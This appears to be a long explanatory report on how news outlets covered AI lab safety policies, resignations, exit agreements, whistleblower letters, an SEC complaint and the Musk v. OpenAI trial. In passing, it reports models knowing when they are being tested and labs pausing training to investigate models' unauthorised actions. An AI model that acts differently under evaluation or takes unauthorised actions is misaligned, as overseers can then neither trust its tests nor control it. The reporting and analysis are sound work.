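Anthropic amended the new policy four times by July 2026, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also made explicit that it remained free to pause in situations the policy did not cover. Later, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic stopped promising a fully unredacted Risk Report to every employee with regular clearance and instead promised one to at least 200 staff.

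Version 3.4 also narrowed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The pace of progress must now actually double, or be expected to, so AI tools that only keep progress from slowing do not meet the threshold. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had proved hard to define.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. The newsletter writer Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amendment to the company's stock market prospectus. Anthropic based the statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can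 be true.

The announcement shows what the rewrite changed. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, though Anthropic measured it differently. Before training or deploying a model that crossed it, the company would have had to either have security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights or use its exception for rivals. Under version 3.4, it must delay only if it is clearly ahead of everyone or if all its close rivals can show that they are safe. With several labs building comparable models, it would struggle to establish either condition.

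## How have news outlets framed resignations and disbanded teams?

Many people have read about a researcher who quit an AI lab in protest, but few will ever compare two versions of a safety framework. The person leaving usually publishes a post, letter or essay, so anyone can check the coverage against it. Reporters have mostly quoted these people accurately, but headlines and summaries have often exaggerated their roles or attributed motives to them that they never expressed.

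A frame is the choice of headline, cause and context that tells readers what kind of story an event is. Four are common in this coverage:

| Frame | What readers take from it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety against profit | The person left because the company put products or revenue first | The person's own account, or other evidence of a dispute over priorities |
| Warning of catastrophe | Someone who knows the technology thinks it could kill vast numbers of people | The person's own prediction |
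| Exodus of staff | Many people are leaving for the same reason | A count, a normal rate of turnover to compare it with, and each person's reason |
| Ordinary career move | People change jobs, and this person did | A new post, the end of a contract or a reason unrelated to safety |

A single article can use several framings. When Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, Fortune (2025) led with his opinion that AI labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity, then added a subheading that described other people's departures as "an exodus of safety researchers".

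### Geoffrey Hinton corrects the New York Times

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had left Google. Its headline was "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". The same day, Hinton objected on Twitter that the article implied he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly.

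The headline was accurate, since Hinton did leave and warn of danger. He objected to the implied motive, which made his warning about a technology look like a complaint about his employer. His correction doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect. In February 2026, CNN put his exit first in a short history of "high-level defections" from AI companies, though "defection" is an odd word for his exit because he praised his employer when he left.

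### Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo leave OpenAI

Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 is the best-supported case of a conflict between safety and profit, but the coverage began before he had given a reason. When he had posted only "I resigned", Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI's safety team was "gradually being hollowed out". It listed three earlier departures, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information.

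Leike then wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until they "reached a breaking point". Goldman and Kahn's headline attributed the claim about shiny products to Leike and fairly summarized his thread.

His co-leader on the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can). Sutskever had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, so he may have just been polite, but reporters can't count him as a public critic on that basis. Another member of the team, the computer scientist Aaronson, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his two-year leave at the company was due to end that summer anyway, so anyone counting departures from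 the team would have to decide whether to include him.

Lawfare, which covers law and national security, went further than Leike. It argued that the best explanation for the end of the Superalignment team was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, and that Leike had "said as much". In the passages it quoted, he had said that his team was short of compute and that products came before safety. Those are serious complaints, but a company can neglect a risk it still believes in. Leike ended his thread by telling OpenAI's staff that they could change its culture and that he was counting on them, which suggests he hadn't given up on the whole company.

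In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) added a number to the exodus framing. Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance research in April, told Goldman that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on AGI safety. If his count is right, about 47% had left, so the headline was accurate in saying "nearly half", a figure it attributed to him. A day later, Fortune added a statement from OpenAI that defended the company's safety record but gave no figure.

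Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up". He couldn't speak for everyone, but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Losing 14 of 30 specialists within months is a lot, but the article gave no turnover rate for the rest of OpenAI, so readers couldn't tell how unusual the loss was at a company whose rivals were always trying to hire its staff.

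### Miles Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

In October 2024 Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which considered how OpenAI and society should prepare for AGI. Meyer covered the news in Fortune under a headline about "yet another AI safety expert", and paired it with a former researcher's allegation that OpenAI had broken copyright law. Meyer wrote that both raised serious questions about the company's "methods, culture, direction, and future".

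Brundage's own message gave less support to that framing. He thought that no leading lab was ready for AGI and that the world wasn't either. The journalist's newsletter, Obsolete, noted that he did not single out OpenAI. A reader who saw only the words "yet another" would probably have guessed that he left in protest at his employer.

Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who had worked closely with Brundage, told colleagues on Slack that she was leaving after almost three and a half years. Futurism reported that Brundage's exit had prompted her decision. She also wrote that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year". This is better evidence for an exodus than a list of names, because Campbell herself connected the two departures.

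By contrast, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's exit as head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, looks much more like a career move. He announced on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had changed jobs within the company. He began the post "I'm an intern!" and explained that, many years after moving into management, he was "back to building". The newsletter Obsolete reported in its headline that he had stepped down "abruptly". It had good reason to cover the change, since OpenAI had put him in charge of catastrophic risk only the previous July. A cheerful post from someone who still works at a company is also weak evidence that all is well there. But nothing in the post indicated the conflict that "abruptly" suggested.

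### One week in February 2026

In the second week of February 2026, news broke of several departures at three labs. The people involved had little in common:

| Who | Role | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Head of the Safeguards Research team | No specific reason; wrote of crises in the world and pressure on values |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Research scientist | Advertising in ChatGPT |
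| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, xAI | Co-founders | None clear; Elon Musk said he had reorganised the company |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | Team of seven | Its leader said its research was "wrapping up" |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Safety executive | OpenAI fired her in January, alleging sex discrimination, which she denies |

Sharma's letter was the most widely quoted and the hardest to interpret. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had seen at Anthropic "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that he planned to study poetry. Two posts on the anonymous blog Intelligibberish include lines that made the letter friendlier to Anthropic, and without them the sentence about values reads more like an accusation against the company. *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves*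 (2026) quotes Sharma as saying he had "achieved what I wanted to here", and *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes his remark that the same pressures exist throughout society.

Hitzig was much more specific in an essay for the New York Times, where she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. Users had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI had promised to label adverts and keep them from influencing answers. The safety-against-profit frame fits her essay well because she made that argument herself.

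The reporting on xAI does not support describing the departures as an ethical protest or a safety warning. Wu and Ba posted friendly farewells. Musk wrote that the reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people", so they may not have chosen to leave.

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* acknowledged that the reasons varied, then concluded that "key people tasked with keeping AI safe are departing over ethical concerns". That reasonably describes Hitzig and perhaps Sharma, but not two co-founders who hadn't publicly complained about anything. The rest of the headline of Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* attributed Sharma's phrase about the world being in peril to researchers at both companies, although Hitzig had written about adverts. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, likewise put the two resignations under one headline about researchers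 "warning of risks", though the risks were very different.

CNN also wrote of a "wave", but distinguished better between the departures. It said that only some of the people leaving had issued warnings and that the co-founders' reasons weren't clear. It also included OpenAI's statement that Beiermeister's firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and Tech Brew remarked that her firing "just happens to come right after" this. The timing gives reporters good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether her opposition led to the firing.

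OpenAI also dissolved its Mission Alignment team that week, as the technology newsletter Platformer first reported. The company had created the seven-person team in 2024 to promote its goal of making AGI benefit all of humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist." Gizmodo later wrote that the team "seems to have been the successor" to the Superalignment team. The names are similar, but the Superalignment team was much larger and did technical research. Closing the Mission Alignment team is some evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but it was a much smaller loss for research than closing the Superalignment team.

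### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the clearest example of a departure framed in terms of catastrophe, and the framing came from Coxon himself. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that the Turkish news site Harici reproduced. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He added that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

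*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff understood this but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Nolan's headline used Coxon's own phrase and attributed it to him. The headline of Huamani's (2026) Associated Press story, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, was milder and left out the accusation against the companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a "whistleblower", which usually means someone who reveals wrongdoing. But Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners in the future. He evidently thought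 that racing was irresponsible in itself, which is a serious charge, but he hadn't exposed a hidden breach.

Two current Anthropic employees supported part of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, said Coxon was "correct" that staff believed AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that the most senior employees were the most worried, and that companies kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. In Nolan's account, both men confirmed that the fear was real, but neither repeated the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

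The computer scientist and writer Newport responded to Hubinger's post with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The headline is wrong, because Hubinger was forecasting an outcome he feared, not threatening to cause it. People can still reasonably argue that those who put the odds so high shouldn't be building the technology.

Some coverage of Coxon was more sceptical. A reporter for Fortune (2026) began with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and complained that such posts left the public anxious and unsure what to do. According to another Fortune (2026) article, more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, though the size of the audience and the political climate were new. When coverage presents each resignation as a new alarm, readers can easily miss that the opinion behind it has been public for years.

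### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson left OpenAI in late September 2026 after three and a half years, and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led the safety team's transparency work, including its system cards. He argued that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and that this approach was becoming unacceptable as its models grew more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

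The better headlines focused on this argument. Deccan Chronicle (2026) ran Bloomberg's story as *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, and Constantin (2026) led with the same comparison in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

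Other coverage linked Robinson's argument to predictions of extinction. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarised his essay, then ended with a former OpenAI employee's estimate that smarter-than-human AI had a roughly 50% chance of wiping out humanity. It added that Coxon had quit "with a similar prediction", although the posts Nolan quoted contain no percentage from Coxon. Robinson's criticism of how a company works doesn't depend on either man's forecast.

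### Inflated titles

Reports gave Robinson more senior job titles as the story spread. Bloomberg called him an "employee focused on AI safety", and Constantin called him a "safety staffer". The News International called him a "safety leader", and LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) described him as "safety systems lead". The Russian state news agency Sputnik called him "Safety Head" in the headline of *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), but identified him in the text as head of the "safety systems transparency team". Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026), a Chinese report that cited the state broadcaster CCTV, described him as head of the whole safety systems team.

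The mistake is easy to make, because dropping the word "transparency" from Sputnik's longer description puts him in charge of the department. OpenAI's head of safety systems had been Johannes Heidecke, who announced his departure in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis.

Anthropic corrected a similar impression in February, telling CNN that Sharma was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. CNN had accurately called him head of the Safeguards Research team, but a hurried reader could easily miss the word "research". Anthropic had an interest in making his departure seem less important, but the correction matters because someone who runs a research team may know little about how the company decides whether to release a model.

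Reporters also gave grander titles to people who hadn't resigned. Nolan called Hubinger Anthropic's alignment science lead, while another Fortune reporter called him its "head of alignment". Futurism called Brundage OpenAI's former "AGI czar", presumably as a joke, but readers couldn't tell from it what he did.

Departures are harder to count when outlets use titles loosely. Gizmodo joked in July that "a head of safety at OpenAI is pretty much always leaving", and admitted to defining safety leadership loosely. Its list included Leike, Brundage and Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research related to mental health. A month later, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* added Chloé Bakalar to a "string of safety leaders". She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, so her departure may well have mattered, but "head of ethics" suggests that she led a department.

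A headline can give someone's rank accurately without explaining why they left. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* was right about Heidecke's rank. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, presented the change as part of merging safety with research, to give safety work an earlier role in launch decisions. Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, had left to co-found a startup. Both exits belong on a list of safety leaders who left OpenAI, but neither counts as a protest unless a reporter can show that it was one.

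### Wrong dates

Outlets gave different dates for Coxon's resignation. Nolan wrote that Coxon posted on Monday (7 September). The Associated Press said Tuesday, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said "late Tuesday", and the Fortune reporter who complained about doomsday posts gave that Tuesday's date, 8 September. The copy on Harici's website is dated 9 September.

The post went up late on Tuesday in the United States, when it was already Wednesday in Turkey, so Harici's date probably reflects the time zone. Monday doesn't fit any of the other accounts and is almost certainly a mistake. Time zones may also explain why some accounts date Leike's "I resigned" to 14 May 2024 and others to 15 May.

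Outlets also gave different dates for the February resignations. CNN and Entrepreneur wrote that Sharma posted his letter on Tuesday, but the post embedded in Entrepreneur's article is dated Monday, 9 February, which matches Tech Brew's report. Entrepreneur's sentence about the "cryptic letter" closely matches CNN's, so the two are probably not independent sources for the date. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* dated Hitzig's essay to Tuesday, while CNN and Tech Brew said Wednesday.

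A one-day difference in dates doesn't affect whether Coxon or Hitzig was right. It matters more when a reporter wants to claim that one event caused another, such as when a resignation and a company announcement fall in the same week. A reporter can check the date in a minute by opening the original post, and can read the full text while there.

### What a resignation can prove

A resignation is good evidence of what a person believes, especially when leaving is expensive. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from raising the company's value. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Giving up the shares doesn't fully prove his sincerity, since he still owned shares in OpenAI, and it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Whether someone quits is also not a reliable measure of their concern.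 Hubinger and Marks share much of Coxon's fear but stayed, presumably because they think they can do more good inside.

Whether a departing employee saw evidence for the belief depends on their job. Leike ran the team that was asking for compute, so he knew whether it was getting enough. Robinson had worked on the safety reports for 12 launches and could judge how much care went into them. Coxon could describe how his colleagues talked about the risks, and he told Axios that models knowing they were being tested was "just a daily fact" of the work. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and his work training models would not necessarily have shown him how its leaders made safety decisions. Kokotajlo told Goldman that it felt as though Altman and Greg Brockman had been "consolidating power" since the boardroom fight, but acknowledged that he had no access to what was happening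 behind the scenes.

It is hard to infer how a whole company behaves from one person's experience. People who are content with their employer rarely write essays about it, so resignation letters are a skewed sample of staff opinion. Some critics also leave quietly to protect their shares or their next job, which can skew the sample the other way. A long list of departures doesn't correct either bias unless reporters know why each person left.

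Some letters give reporters something specific to investigate. They can check Hitzig's prediction about adverts against OpenAI's later conduct, but Sharma wrote about values without naming a decision they could look up. Leike's complaint about compute was the most useful, because OpenAI had publicly promised that compute and Fortune could ask other people who knew the team's work whether the team had received it.

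## What did former employees' letters, complaints and testimony add?

Some former OpenAI employees went beyond resignation posts by leaking contracts, signing open letters, complaining to a regulator, and testifying in the Senate and in court. The contracts were the best of this evidence because the company's own wording showed why so few people would let reporters name them. The letters and testimony put names to complaints that had mostly come from unnamed sources, but contained fewer new facts than the headlines suggested.

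### Why the form of a statement matters

An unnamed source may lose their job if the company works out who they are. But if they exaggerate, readers will never know whom to blame. People who speak in other ways usually have more to lose by being wrong:

| Form | Why readers might trust it | What the author risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous quotation | The newsroom knows who the source is | Dismissal or lost shares if the company identifies them |
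| Signed letter | Readers can look up the authors, and the company can answer them | Reputation, future jobs and possibly a lawsuit |
| Complaint to a regulator | The agency can demand documents, and lying to it is a crime | Retaliation, although the law forbids it, and prosecution for lying |
| Sworn testimony | Lying is perjury, and at a trial the other side can cross-examine | Prosecution for lying, and public questions about motives |

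Sworn witnesses can still be mistaken, and they sometimes repeat what a colleague told them. Open letters tend to be vague because everyone who signs has to agree on the text. A complaint gives only one side's account until the regulator investigates.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation, Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for life. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned as part of their pay, which were often worth millions of dollars.

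When someone resigned, OpenAI (2024) sent a letter giving them 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units, its version of shares. Anyone who signed promised never to make disparaging statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. They could discuss the terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant or close family. If they broke these promises, OpenAI could take back the units and claim damages, and an arbitrator would hear the dispute instead of a jury.

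Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The text of the 2024 release was slightly less strict, since its secrecy clause covered only the terms and the money involved, but few people would have risked their shares by relying on that difference.

After the story ran, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. The next day Altman apologised on X for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then obtained hundreds of pages of documents that made his denial harder to believe. On 22 May it reported that Jason Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day warning, and that Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that held the equity. The incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling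 it.

Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents, but not that he read every clause. Kwon told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, so at least some people at OpenAI knew about the problem before Vox reported it. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his apology.

The leaked emails also showed how OpenAI pressured people to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". A former employee who consulted a lawyer was then told that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. Altman could truthfully say that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's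 equity, because the company did not need to carry out the threat if it persuaded people to sign. But a former employee might still own shares that he had no way to sell.

Within a week of the first story, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed.

Piper presented the agreement as the reason former employees had said so little about why people were leaving. That is convincing as a general explanation but much less so for any particular person. Leike published his criticism on the same morning as the Vox story, and Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Piper wrote that Kokotajlo "had to surrender" a huge sum. The New York Times put his equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and wrote that he was prepared to forfeit it. The Times' wording is more consistent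 with OpenAI's assurance that it had not cancelled anyone's shares.

Because of the agreements, reporters could not assume that a former employee who stayed silent before May 2024 was happy with the company.

### Two open letters

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a letter published on 4 June 2024, asked AI companies to let their staff speak about risks. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and seven of them gave their names. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

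The signatories argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the labs to account while governments had little oversight of them. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to allow open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

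The boldest demand was that companies should not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that once a proper anonymous process existed, staff should use it first, but they wanted staff to be free to go to the public until then.

The letter was about the right to make accusations and contained almost none, but its signatories were more specific in interviews. Kokotajlo told the Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. He said that he had urged Altman in 2023 to spend more time and resources guarding against AI's risks, and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. His main example of a safety failure was the India release, which he knew about second-hand and which Microsoft disputed at the time. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, objected to a habit of releasing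 things and fixing them afterwards.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed, but acknowledged that the signatories' agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin. That explanation is plausible even though OpenAI had released most former staff from the ban on criticism twelve days earlier, because the confidentiality agreement employees signed when they joined stayed in force after they left. Kokotajlo could therefore call the company reckless, but he might still have got into trouble for publishing an internal document that proved it.

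The Times counted nine current and former OpenAI employees in the group, but eleven signed the published letter. The Times may have counted only the organised group, or two people may have signed late.

Nolan reported that more than 1,300 people working at leading labs, including senior researchers at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter in July 2026. They asked for ways to slow down automated AI development, in which AI does more of the work of building AI. The letter had a hundred times as many signatories as the one in 2024, whose signatories had instead asked for protection for people who criticise the labs.

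So many signatures are strong evidence that the concern had spread well beyond a few people who had quit, but they don't show that any lab broke a particular commitment. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

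### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They sent the SEC's chairman a seven-page follow-up letter on 1 July. The Washington Post (2024) obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office and reported it on 13 July.

It is unclear how many people were behind the complaint. The Post referred to "whistleblowers" and quoted one. The letter represented "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Their lawyer used the same phrase. A formal complaint can therefore be as anonymous to readers as a newspaper quotation, although the regulator can ask for the contracts.

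The complaint covered OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. One of these, the exit release from 2024, is public, and it supports the claims only in part:

| Claim in the SEC letter | What the 2024 exit release provided |
|---|---|
| Staff had to give up whistleblower awards | Staff gave up money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf, which may or may not include an SEC award |
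| Staff needed the company's consent to give information to federal authorities | Staff needed written consent to disclose confidential information, but another clause let them inform any state or federal agency |
| The ban on disparagement had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC | The release did not mention the SEC, but the clause about agencies applied to the whole agreement |

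This doesn't disprove the complaint, because the other agreements may have been stricter. An employee without a lawyer might also have missed the permission to inform agencies, which OpenAI put in a paragraph about giving up legal claims. In the next paragraph, the employee released the company from claims about "whistleblowing".

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every agreement with a non-disclosure clause, tell current and former staff about their right to report violations, and pay a fine for each improper contract. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, which established the SEC's whistleblower programme (Kohn, 2024, *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*), but the SEC had made no such finding. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected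 disclosures, and that OpenAI had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

The Post's article described restrictive contracts, but no case of OpenAI silencing an engineer who had evidence of a dangerous model. Readers could easily have imagined such a case from the headline, "OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say", although it correctly attributed the charge.

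Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether it had opened an investigation. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask, among other things, how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. The last two answers would have shown how the consent rule worked in practice.

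Grassley was less careful in retelling the Post's story about GPT-4o. He wrote that multiple employees had admitted that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" safety protocols. The preparedness employee who described the schedule as squeezed had also said the team had enough time to complete the tests.

The SEC still enforces the rule at issue. In May 2026, it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker under the rule over separation agreements that discouraged whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

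### The Senate hearing

On 17 September 2024 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal held a hearing on insiders' views of AI oversight. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses: Saunders, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, the former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell, and David Evan Harris, a policy adviser in California.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told senators that he had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and that companies like it were raising billions of dollars to build AGI. He most directly criticized the company's protection of its systems, saying "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). Witnesses at the hearing argued that AI needed regulation and that the federal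 government was doing too little.

Saunders testified under his own name about a company where he had worked, so his testimony is better evidence than a remark from someone "familiar with" OpenAI. Knowingly misleading Congress can also be a crime. But senators ask about what interests them, and nobody on the panel represented OpenAI or could cross-examine him on its behalf. His account also ends in February 2024, when he left.

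### Musk v. OpenAI

Opposing lawyers questioned OpenAI's critics under oath in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. He sought $150 billion in damages for its charitable arm and Altman's removal from the board. OpenAI argued that Musk wanted to slow it down to help his own AI company, xAI.

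Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited what the trial could establish about safety. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Safety still came up repeatedly, including when Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the race between companies could itself be dangerous. But the jury had to decide whose account of OpenAI's mission and finances was more credible, so a verdict for either side would not have settled whether the company neglected safety.

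Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Miles Brundage on AGI readiness, testified for Musk on 7 May. She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products. She also said she had worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 lacked their predecessors' safety experience. When OpenAI dissolved her team, it offered the members a chance to find other jobs at the company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and left.

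Under cross-examination, Campbell acknowledged that building commercial AI products took a lot of computing power. That helped OpenAI, since Altman later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money for powerful and safe AI. But she weakened the concession by adding that this computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her claim is hard to reconcile with the Superalignment team's plan, which depended on vast amounts of computing power.

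Mira Murati's recorded testimony, which the jury heard the day before, was also mixed. She described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said he had at times deceived her and others. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to explain his firing more fully, because she feared that the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Murati has since founded a competing AI company, but if she had simply wanted to damage Altman, she would probably have left out that she had wanted him to stay.

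Two former board members were harsher. Tasha McCauley said in a video deposition that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She listed resistance to oversight, lies and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. Shivon Zilis said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so jurors had reason to treat her evidence with caution. McCauley had voted to fire Altman, so she was in effect defending her own decision.

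Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever against him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

The testimony strongly supported earlier reporting that directors and executives did not trust what Altman told them. The New Yorker had described this distrust in April 2026, relying partly on Sutskever's memos, and Murati and McCauley said similar things under oath. Campbell confirmed that OpenAI had broken up the AGI Readiness team, and she shared Leike's view that the company had shifted toward products. None of this testimony quantified the Superalignment team's compute or showed that OpenAI had launched a dangerous model.

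Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The New Yorker had reported only that Altman told Murati the model did not need approval. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that no board should tolerate such conduct, assuming Molo could prove it. Schizer had no knowledge of what Altman did, so his testimony does not confirm Molo's claim.

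Reports of the trial contain mistakes too. The Mendocino Voice wrote that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her team and the Superalignment team. OpenAI had already closed the Superalignment team that May, five months before it closed hers. Either Campbell or the reporter may have confused the two events. The Piedmont Exedra printed the same account, but that doesn't corroborate it, because the two outlets ran versions of a single article. The versions disagree about whether the lawyer who cross-examined Schizer represented OpenAI or Microsoft.

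### Three researchers leave OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Sinkewicz (2026) repeated the story in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, as did several other reporters, mostly relying on the Journal.

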